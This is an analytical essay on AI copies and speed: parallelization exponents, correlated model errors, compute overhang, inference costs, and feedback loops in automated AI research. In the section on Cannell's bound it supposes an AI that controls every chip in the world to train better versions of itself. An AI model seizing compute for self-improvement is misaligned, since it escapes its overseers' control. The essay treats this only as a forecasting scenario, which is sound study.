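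Yudkowsky also discusses a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, with advice from four young chess stars. Kasparov won in 62 moves, but Yudkowsky judged that the team had played far better than its best member could have alone. The team's members could share their analysis only in words. They might have done even better if they could have copied the best player's skill, or copied one player's grasp of a position into a hundred others. Yudkowsky later noted that the game is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during play.

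Trammell agrees that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and need no training. He expects this to bring a large one-time improvement, but he still expects a limit on how many can work productively at once.

The exponent λ also gives a rough test of when one faster mind is better than many copies. A mind *k* times as fast does *k* times as much in a year if nothing makes it wait, so replacing *m* ordinary copies with it gets more done if *k* is greater than *m*^λ. Fast mode on Claude Opus 4.8 gave 2.5 times the speed for roughly the price of five ordinary copies, which gets more done if λ is below 0.57. At fast mode's launch price on Opus 4.6, the same speed cost as much as 15 copies, so λ had to be below 0.34. In Sankaralingam's estimates for DeepSeek-V3, one copy at 57 times the speed replaces 2,700 ordinary copies, which gives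 a threshold of 0.51. Economists can't yet say whether λ for research is above or below these thresholds.

### Copies that think alike

Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of one model all start with the same biases, while human researchers differ in what they know and how they think.

Statistics shows how quickly this reduces the value of numbers. Suppose *N* copies each estimate something and their owner averages the answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as good as one taken from

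*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 copies are worth about five independent ones, and no number of copies is worth more than five.

Measurements suggest that language models' answers are highly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Many of these models came from different companies, so copies of a single model presumably agree even more often. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were variations on time as a river or a weaver.

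Research ideas repeat as well. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics. After they removed duplicates, only about 200 per topic remained. Generating ten times as many ideas would therefore have produced far fewer than ten times as many distinct ones.

Duplication can also come from poor timing. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents (copies that act through tools) that shared notes while rewriting a software library in low-level machine instructions. Two of them chose and built the same feature next. One then posted a note claiming its line of work, but the other would have seen the claim only if it had checked that note. Within 13 minutes, both had built the same two features, and neither duplicate improved the best score.

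The usual reply is that owners can make copies differ, most easily by giving them different instructions. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested this on research problems that included speeding up programs for graphics chips. Agents that had specialised roles and shared their experience produced programs that ran in 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those from agents that only shared. They also beat agents working independently by 1.9% to 27.5%, and did better in all seven comparisons. These results suggest that roles help reliably, but sometimes hardly at all.

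Giving copies different roles doesn't change what they know. If the training data contained an error about chemistry, the copy playing the chemist and the copy playing the critic will probably both believe it. Training the copies differently varies them more, and Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones, because networks are easier to alter than brains. But copies with very different weights are harder to merge, so an owner who trains for variety loses some of the benefit of pooled learning.

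A team whose members all think of the same good idea can still do well on a problem that a known idea will solve. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 turning a raw language model with four billion weights into a useful assistant. They settled early on one recipe and mostly recombined known methods. Their model scored 67.3 on the main set of tests, against 66.5 for the version released by the original model's developer.

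### More attempts or longer thought

The simplest use of copies is to have each one try the whole problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *N* succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give 99%. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found that a model that fixed 15.9% of a set of software bugs in one attempt fixed 56% when it had 250. Automatic tests picked out the correct fixes. On problems without such tests, a vote or another model had to choose the answer, and extra attempts stopped helping after a few hundred.

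Repeated attempts work badly on long chains of reasoning. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, a copy gets each one right half the time, and nobody can spot a mistake until the end. Only about one attempt in a million will succeed. If somebody can check each step before the copy moves on, the whole solution takes about 40 tries at single steps, because each step needs two on average. Being able to check work easily partway through a task can therefore matter more than the number of copies.

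One copy can also use the same computing power to think for longer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared revising one answer with making many separate attempts on mathematics problems, at equal compute. Repeated revision worked best on easier problems, while harder ones needed a mix of revision and fresh attempts. In *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes abandoned correct answers when they thought for longer, and that taking a vote among several shorter attempts was up to 20% more accurate for the same number of tokens.

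A more recent comparison includes a team that communicates. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model with 120 billion weights to work in organisations, where one copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others. They compared four arrangements:

- one agent working normally
- one agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team
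- eight agents that worked separately, after which another copy chose the best answer
- the team of up to eight hires, which divided the work and exchanged messages

Across 12 sets of tests, all the arrangements that used extra computing beat the single agent by about the same amount. They differed mainly in how long they took. The team took about a third as long as the agent that kept thinking, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents, where the slowest had to finish before one of their answers could be chosen.

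These times assume that every agent writes 50 tokens per second. Apart from time spent running tools, a single agent writing 150 tokens per second would have finished at about the same time as the team, with a similar average score. So on these tests, eight copies did roughly the work of one mind three times as fast. The team is probably cheaper on today's hardware, judging by the price of Anthropic's fast mode.

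The averages combine tasks with opposite results. The team beat the separate agents by 11.8 percentage points on professional assignments that it could divide up. The separate agents won by 7.8 points on a test of finding obscure facts. On that test, at least one of eight attempts often succeeds, and the copy choosing among them can recognise the right answer.

Some problems may never divide well. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem inherently serial if adding a reasonable number of processors can't greatly shorten the chain of steps needed to solve it. More exactly, a problem counts as parallel if the number of steps grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, while the number of processors grows no faster than a power of that size. They argue that simulating many interacting bodies is inherently serial, as is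 much of mathematical reasoning and planning. A language model does a fixed number of sequential steps for each token, so it has to write more tokens to follow a longer chain.

The argument relies on a widely believed but unproven mathematical conjecture and concerns exact answers to the hardest cases. In practice, people often find shortcuts. For example, an astronomer can predict an eclipse without working out the moon's position every night until then.

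### Teams on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and teams of up to four agents. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so each member of a team could do less than an agent working alone. The comparison tests whether dividing a fixed amount of computing among several agents improves performance.

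Whether a team did better than a single agent depended almost entirely on the task. In financial analysis, a team under a coordinator scored 0.631, 80.8% higher than a single agent's 0.349. One member could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and finished. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, so only the third had useful work to do.

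Across all six sets of tasks, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents. They did especially badly on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A formula that predicted scores from features of the task and team explained only 37% of the variation on new cases, though it picked the best arrangement 87% of the time.

AI companies report better results from teams of agents, usually with more computing. In *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), Anthropic said that a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's own research tests. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. The advantage was much smaller for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online. Its system card gives scores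 of 86.57% for several agents and 83.73% for the best single-agent set-up.

The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, to direct a swarm of up to 100 subagents. The company reported that using swarms raised the model's BrowseComp score from 60.6% to 78.4% and finished tasks up to 4.5 times as fast. If all 100 subagents were working, a 4.5-fold speedup would mean, by Amdahl's law, that about 21% of the work was sequential. Moonshot trained only the directing agent and kept the subagents' weights fixed, partly because it's hard to tell how much each agent contributed to a result.

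Larger teams aren't always better. The table shows how Zarov and colleagues' model scored, in percent, as the chief executive could hire more agents.

| Task | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional assignments | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| Research reports | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 |
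| Command-line tasks | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 |

The scores for fixing software are all multiples of 1/51, so the test was probably small and some of the differences may be luck. But other work also finds a limit around this size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination overhead dominated.

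One reason is that the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of agents. Eight agents form 28 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. In a hierarchy where every agent except the one at the top reports to one other, 1,000 agents need only 999 links. Zarov and colleagues' organisations became more hierarchical without instructions to do so. By the end of training, 11% of the agents hired for software projects were lead engineers, up from about 1%. Lead engineers used tools to build things about twice as often as the other specialists did, and the chief executive followed the project mainly by reading the lead's work.

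Two other models did worse on 12 of 16 tests when working in the same kind of organisation than when working alone, perhaps because nobody had trained them to work that way. So λ for AI teams isn't fixed, and it should rise as developers train models for teamwork and give them better tools.

### More agents on one research problem

To measure how well AI research can be divided among agents, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of them the same problem for a fixed time. He suggests using the problem of improving a small language model's training. Several teams have tried smaller versions of this, mostly with autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the code that trains a small model, runs a five-minute experiment and keeps the change if the model improves. Fortune (2026) reports that the code is 630 lines long, far simpler than what a leading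 laboratory uses.

SkyPilot, a company that makes software for running jobs on rented chips, gave one agent 16 graphics chips, which let it test six model sizes at once and see the trend immediately. The agent reached its best result in about eight hours. The company estimated that running the experiments one at a time would have taken about 72 hours. This tested parallel experiments directed by a single mind.

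The ninefold gain with 16 chips is hard to extrapolate because it fits both Amdahl's law and a parallelization exponent. If Amdahl's law describes it, about 5% of the work was sequential, and 1,000 chips would make the research 19 times as fast. If a parallelization exponent describes it, λ was about 0.79, and 1,000 chips would make the research nearly 240 times as fast.

Adding agents has given mixed results. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a group of agents split itself into teams for the model's architecture, training schedule and optimizer (the rule for updating weights). The group needed 34 experiments to reach a result that a single agent reached after 65. In a second comparison, the single agent found no improvements in 100 experiments, while the group found seven. The group may have done more thinking per experiment, which these counts don't measure.

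*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found no benefit from running four agents in parallel on a similar problem of training a small model. On a programming-contest puzzle, four agents beat one by 21%, but they gained only another 1.2% over the second half of their budget. Sharing messages didn't prevent this slowdown. Periodically wiping the agents' working memory helped, because they stopped following old lines of thought. On one problem, a team that did this ended 15% ahead of agents that worked in parallel and kept their memories. Fresh copies of a mind can apparently supply some of the variety that the original has lost.

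*AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for how the scores of AI research agents rise with the number of subagents *N* and the time *t*:

score = 100 × *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = α × log(γ*t* + 1) × log(β*N* + 1)

Here α, β and γ are constants that depend on the system. Suppose β*N* is 9 and *g* is 1, which gives a score of 50. With about ten times as many subagents, *g* doubles and the score rises to 67. Another tenfold increase brings it to 75. Time enters the formula in the same way, so the formula implies that copies can always substitute for time. This is partly an assumption, because the formula was designed so that the score approaches 100 with unlimited subagents, however little time they have, which rules out a sequential minimum. The formula may predict well for modest numbers of agents and still fail for a million.

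### Which work suits copies

Copies do best on work that splits into independent parts and is easy to check, as software often does. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 can start hundreds of subagents in one session to make changes across hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Mathematical proof may be similar, since a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. According to Zarov and colleagues, the group that produced OpenAI's final proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had around 10,000 agents. This shows that 10,000 agents can work on one proof, but it doesn't show that 1,000 would have taken longer.

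People can sometimes rearrange a job so that many copies can work on it at once. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. They made good progress while they had many separate failures to fix. When they tried to compile Linux, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini then had an established compiler handle most of Linux's files and gave each copy a different selection of the rest, so the copies again had separate bugs to work on.

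When a task is a long chain of steps that each depend on the last, such as the Minecraft plans or Rivest's squarings, speed helps much more than extra copies do. Copies can still save a little time by guessing ahead. Suppose each step has ten possible results. While one copy works on a step, ten others can start on the next one, each assuming a different result, and a hundred can start on the one after that. So 111 copies can work on three steps at once, and 1,111 can work on four. Each further step needs about ten times as many copies, unless the copies can guess which results are likely.

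When work has to wait on physical events, more copies help only if they have more equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own robot and tested its own ideas about how to train it, while borrowing successful methods from the others. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method. A single mind a hundred times as fast, with one robot, would have spent most of its time waiting for the robot to move. A medical trial that follows its patients for five years would still take at least that long, although a faster mind could plan it in an afternoon and more copies with more clinics could run other trials alongside it.

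## How many copies can run when training ends, and how fast can the number grow?

A computer cluster that has just finished training a large language model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it the same day. The number falls sharply if the model needs long chains of reasoning to do a person's job. Once copies fill the existing chips, their number can grow only as fast as factories make new chips or engineers find ways to run each copy with less computing power.

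### Counting the copies

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running a model takes about two. Suppose a model with *W* weights learns from *D* tokens in *T* seconds. Its cluster must then perform 6 × *W* × *D* / *T* operations per second. A copy that produces *r* tokens per second needs 2 × *W* × *r*. Dividing one by the other gives

number of copies = 3 × *D* / (*T* × *r*)

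The number of weights cancels out in the calculation of how many copies can run when training ends, because a larger model takes more compute to run but also needs a larger cluster to finish training in the same time.

If training used 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, and took 90 days, the cluster could then produce 5.8 million tokens per second. That is enough to run about 580,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each, slightly faster than human thought by Steinhardt's lower measure. Since the copies could run all day and night, they would work as many hours as 1.7 million people working eight-hour days. A single copy running at that speed would take more than 140,000 years to use as many operations as its training did.

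The formula assumes that chips do as much useful arithmetic per second when running a model as when training it. An H100 in a well-run training job sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 40% of its peak with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed in October 2025 that chips running models reach only 5% to 30% of their peak, because they spend so much time reading memory. But many models can run on 8-bit numbers, which doubles the H100's peak. With both corrections, the formula gives about 145,000 to 870,000 copies.

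Reinforcement learning raises the number of copies that can run when training ends, because it adds to the computing used in training without making the model larger. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training (learning from existing text) when it developed Grok 4. A laboratory that did both in the same 90 days would need a cluster twice as large as for pre-training alone, and could then run twice as many copies.

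Larger training runs also tend to allow more copies. Developers usually increase weights and data together, so 100 times the computation means roughly ten times as many weights and ten times as much data. By the formula, training on ten times the data in the same 90 days allows ten times as many copies.

### Compute overhang

Being able to run so many copies at once is a case of compute overhang, in which enough hardware for very many copies already exists when the first capable model is ready. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a popular argument that cheap hardware as powerful as the brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg summarised the paper's reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

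If hardware is the obstacle to AI, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as the biggest computer they can afford can run it. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so the number of copies can grow only as hardware improves. If software is the obstacle, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time researchers find them, they'll have enough hardware to run many copies immediately. Salamon (2011) added that the hardware might by then run an AI far faster than a human thinks.

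Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would start gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late. He found it hard to make a coherent case for a late but gradual start. He leaned towards software as the real obstacle, since hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without making machines anything like a billion times more intelligent.

The first half of that conclusion is weaker for modern neural networks. Sandberg expected an early AI to start gradually because the first copy would use up nearly all the available hardware. But training a modern network takes so much more computing than running it that a laboratory with barely enough computing power for the training can run hundreds of thousands of copies. An overhang can therefore exist even if hardware was the limit on AI, so an early AI could also start suddenly.

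*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 LessWrong post by devrandom, used real hardware to estimate the overhang. One H100 could produce about 2,000 tokens per second in total from a model with 70 billion weights, and Meta had trained such a model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. The cluster could therefore produce 48 million tokens per second, enough to run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens per second each. Devrandom argued that if a model of human ability had the same ratios, its copies might form a collective superintelligence as soon as training ended.

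That cluster was much larger than the model needed, and could have finished the training in about eight days at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. Meta was also training a model with about 400 billion weights, which would run at roughly a sixth of the speed. The cluster could run about 210,000 copies of that model at 40 tokens per second each, reasonably close to the 145,000 that the formula gives at that speed.

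Starting the copies would take little time. If one server can send another a trillion-weight model in 80 seconds, and each server passes the file on as soon as it has it, 3,000 servers with eight chips each will all have the model in about 16 minutes. Any employer would need years to recruit and train 200,000 people.

Some commenters on the post doubted that this would change much, because the world already has eight billion human minds and another million might have a large economic effect without transforming everything. devrandom replied that the post's definition of human-level AI was well above the average person, and that the copies could concentrate on improving AI while most people are busy keeping civilisation running. A million extra workers would be a small addition to the world's workforce, but Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories have only about 10,000 employees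 between them.

A better objection is that the previous model may already be doing most of the work. devrandom conceded that a team of less capable models might reach human level first, using more hardware per worker, which would shrink the overhang. If last year's model could do 90% of a job and a million copies of it were already running, a new model that can do 95% would mostly take over the same chips, and the number of AI workers would barely change on the day training ended. The sudden start that devrandom expects requires a new model that can do important work no earlier model could do, even with a great deal of computing.

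### Workers that think for a long time

OpenAI's 2024 o1 model improved its answers by writing long chains of reasoning before it replied. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord pointed out that this could greatly reduce the number of copies, because if a model needs 100 times as much computing for each task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks at once. In the example above, the 580,000 workers would become 5,800.

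In the later version of the essay, Ord notes that one could equally describe this as the same number of copies, each working 100 times more slowly. A model that would otherwise work at ten times human speed would then take ten times as long as a person.

Long reasoning also makes each AI worker expensive. Ord argues that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers and governments would then have some time to study them before companies used them widely. Forecasters had often expected these systems to cost much less than human labour, so that their owners could earn large profits and spend them on chips for more copies.

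The fall to 1% may be an overestimate, because the alternative to longer reasoning, a larger model, also needs more computing. Ord's own rule of thumb is that ten times as much computing at run time improves a model about as much as five times as much pre-training. By that rule, 100 times the reasoning is worth 25 times the pre-training, which would usually mean a model with about five times as many weights. Each token from that model would take five times as much computing. On the same chips, the model that reasons for longer could therefore do about 5% as many tasks as the equally capable larger model.

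Most work probably doesn't need the longest reasoning either. Suppose a tenth of a worker's tasks take 100 times the usual number of tokens and the rest take no extra. The average task then takes 10.9 times the usual number, so the cluster could support about 53,000 workers.

Developers can also move some of the reasoning into training. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network guided a search through thousands of possible moves, and the search found better moves than the network suggested by itself. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search, which made it play better even without searching, and then repeated the process. If the same method works for general reasoning, a laboratory could do much of the long thinking once, during training, and then run copies that need less of it.

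### Falling costs

Epoch AI replied to Ord that the burden might not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls so quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and David Roodman put the fall at about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year, since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of five to ten times a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. An older Epoch AI analysis found declines of nine to 900 times a year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

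If the computing needed falls by a factor of 13 each year, a worker that needs 100 times too much would be down to the right amount in about 22 months. If it falls by a factor of five each year, that would take nearly three years.

The number of copies on a fixed set of chips will probably rise more slowly than these prices fall. *The Price of Progress* attributes the decline to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. If a company cuts its profit margin or buys newer chips, its customers pay less, but its old chips don't run more copies.

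Average prices can also mislead because they depend on which models businesses choose. American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September, according to data from the spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). But between early August and September, the share of usage going to leading models fell from about 53% to 45%, so part of the drop in average price may come from businesses choosing less capable models.

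Laboratories may also use the savings to run their best models even longer on each task. Each new ability could then appear first in a few expensive copies and become cheap a year or two later, so AI labour would grow quickly but not instantly.

### Estimates for real laboratories

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI had enough hardware for about seven million digital workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. These workers could do only tasks AI could already do, so the estimate didn't mean that OpenAI could replace seven million people.

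Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day. OpenAI probably had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s and used about 480,000 of them to run models. Depending on the size of GPT-5, those chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

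The harder step was deciding how many tokens make a day's work. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. By that measure, its output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives 100,000 workers.

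*Compute as People* estimates that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, again counting only tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, 480,000 H100s running all day would do 23 million hours of expert work, as much as 2.9 million people working eight hours each. This rough figure is below Epoch AI's central estimate but well within its range.

The number of chat users that chips can serve is a poor guide to how many full-time AI workers they can support. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) points out that most AI products spend much of their time waiting for a person's next instruction. An agent that works continuously uses far more computing than a user who asks a question every few minutes.

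A newer estimate, published by Epoch AI's Jason Li on 2 October 2026, is based on the supply of memory. Li calculated that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. Another Epoch AI analysis found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. With the same share of this memory, the three companies could run about 7 to 51 million agents on leading models.

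### Cannell's bound

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argued from the world's stock of chips that an AI couldn't become vastly more capable in a few days. He assumed that each cycle of self-improvement requires a new training run, and that each further level of ability takes ten times as much computing as the last.

In 2023 he estimated that the world had fewer than a million top graphics chips. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, a million chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day, or 6 × 10²⁶ a week. He estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. If it took 10²⁶, the next level would take 10²⁷, so even an AI that controlled every chip couldn't reach it within a week.

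At the lower figure, Cannell thought an AI might gain three levels in a week, but by his own numbers it would gain only two. The levels would require 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, and the third alone would take the chips more than a week. The AI would reach it after about 13 days.

He thought even this unlikely, because the AI would need a far better design than other teams had. It would also need most of the world's chips, of which he guessed only about a tenth were available to rent, and it would have to train across all of them efficiently. Otherwise it could use only a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power, and each cycle would take 10 to 100 times as long. Methods such as DiLoCo have since made training across distant sites more practical, though nobody has shown that it works across all the world's chips.

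Cannell's limit of a million chips is out of date. OpenAI alone probably had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in late 2025. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had at most 30% of the world's AI computing power, the world had the equivalent of at least 3.7 million H100s. The table applies Cannell's assumptions to larger stocks of chips.

| Chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second | Operations in a week | Levels gained in a week if human level takes 10²⁴ | Levels gained in a week if human level takes 10²⁶ |
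|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2 | 0 |
| 3.7 million | 2 × 10²⁷ | 3 | 1 |
| 10 million | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3 | 1 |
| 100 million | 6 × 10²⁸ | 4 | 2 |

Each tenfold increase in chips adds only one level, so Cannell's argument has held up better than his estimate of the number of chips. The last column is probably more relevant, because Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 after pre-training. Reaching human-level ability with 10²⁴ therefore seems optimistic without much better algorithms. Better algorithms could also reduce the computing power each level requires, though Cannell argued that a sudden improvement of several orders of magnitude was unlikely.

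His bound limits how quickly an AI can train better versions of itself, but we can infer little from it about how many copies of the current version could run. At devrandom's figure of 2,000 tokens per second per chip, a million H100s could run 50 million copies of a model with 70 billion weights, without any new training.

### After the existing chips are full

Once an owner has filled every available chip, running more copies requires new chips, which Cannell notes take months or years to arrive. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of digital workers suggests that the number of AI chips can double in a year, much faster than any human workforce grows. OpenAI's spending on computing grew from $6 billion to $13 billion in the year to mid-2025.

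Newer chips also provide more computing per dollar. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. An owner with a fixed budget could therefore buy about 37 times as much computing. This gain is already part of the fall in AI prices, so a forecaster who multiplies the two will count it twice.

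AI labour grows more suddenly if suitable hardware is already available to run the copies. The table uses the 90-day training example to compare how long it would take to reach 580,000 workers. The factory in the last row is invented.

| Case | Workers when training ends | Time to reach 580,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing digital chips, with ordinary token use | 580,000 | Under an hour |
| Each worker needs 100 times the tokens, and only the number of chips grows, doubling every year | 5,800 | 6.6 years |
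| Each worker needs 100 times the tokens, and costs fall 13-fold a year on a constant budget | 5,800 | 22 months |
| Each worker needs a new unit of hardware, and a factory makes 10,000 a month | 0 | 58 months |

In the first row, labour rises almost instantly, then grows more slowly as more chips arrive. In the second and third rows, it grows from a small base, much as Sandberg expected for an AI that hardware had held back. A workforce that doubles every year would still grow extraordinarily fast, but governments and employers would have advance warning.

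The last row could describe chips like Taalas's, whose two-month production time would add to the wait, or analog units that somebody has to teach. If the factory's output doubled each year, the wait would fall from 58 months to about 30, which is still far from sudden.

Teaching analog units could be expensive, but it wouldn't necessarily make the number of trained units rise more gradually. A laboratory could record one teacher's outputs and use them to train a million units at the same time. If the blank units already existed and training took a month, a million workers would become available at once at the end of that month. The rise would be gradual only if the factory still had to make the units, or if the laboratory had too little equipment to teach them all at the same time.

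## How do copies and speed change the pace of automated AI research?

Once AI systems do AI research, each improvement they make to the algorithms lets the same chips run more, faster, or better AI researchers, who then work on the next improvement. Whether this feedback loop speeds up or dies away depends on how much extra researchers help and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Extra speed probably helps more than extra copies, but both help much less if there are too few chips for experiments. In 2026 AI was clearly speeding up research at AI companies, though probably not enough for progress to keep accelerating without ever more chips and staff.

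### The loop as an equation

Growth models usually track algorithmic efficiency, *A*. If *A* doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train an AI model of a given ability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that from 2019, when GPT-2 was released, to 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a language model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700.

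They start from a growth equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is

growth rate of *A* = *N*^λ / *A*^β

Here *N* is the number of researchers, λ is the parallelization exponent, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed human staff, growth slows as *A* rises, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

Now suppose that AIs replace the human researchers and the number of chips stays the same. Doubling *A* lets those chips run about twice as many copies, so *N* grows in proportion to *A*, and

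growth rate of *A* = *A*^λ / *A*^β = *A*^(λ − β)

(This assumes that better algorithms make a model cheaper to run by as much as they make it cheaper to train, which isn't always true.)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, each doubling of *A* takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, *A* would reach infinity in less than eight years. Real algorithms must reach some limit before then, but progress could be extraordinarily fast until they do. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so growth slows.

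Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β more easily than λ or β separately. When growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of research effort. The loop accelerates if the ratio is above 1. But when a laboratory suddenly gets many more researchers, the size of the first jump depends on λ itself.

### Spending the gain on copies or on speed

An operator can use some efficiency gains to run copies faster instead of running more of them. If better algorithms achieve the same ability with half the weights, a chip can read the weights in half the time. Every copy in the batch then runs twice as fast, without the operator having to cut the number of copies.

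A researcher who works twice as fast does twice as much, if nothing makes her wait. With a fixed number of copies that get faster in proportion to *A*, the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(1 − β)

Progress now accelerates whenever β is below 1, even if the work divides badly among copies. In the earlier example where progress fizzled, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.7, each doubling would now take 19% less time than the last.

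The same algorithms could lead to an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how their owner uses the gains. Communication delays between chips limit how fast copies can run, and even fast copies have to wait for their experiments.

### Davidson's forecasts

Davidson's 2023 model was one of the first detailed models of this loop. According to Astral Codex Ten's post *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, his main prediction was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

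Davidson assumed that AI labour would be cheap. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he calculated that running as much computation as a human brain does would cost about $10 an hour, so an AI that could do a task would usually do it for less than a person charges. Ord's later argument about long chains of reasoning casts doubt on this assumption, at least for the first human-level systems. Davidson noted in a footnote that these systems might be very expensive at first.

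His model also had a bottleneck outside research. With buildings, machines and technology held fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as bricks. He therefore put more weight on AI's abilities than on economic growth when he measured takeoff.

In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated how much the loop could speed up AI progress through software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. They ran simulations with a range of guesses for the initial speedup, the returns to research, and the distance to the limits of software. They put about a 60% chance on more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, happening in less than one year, and about a 20% chance on more than ten years of progress happening in that time. Most of the inputs were judgements, so these probabilities are best read as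 careful guesses.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
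| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has hired rapidly | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

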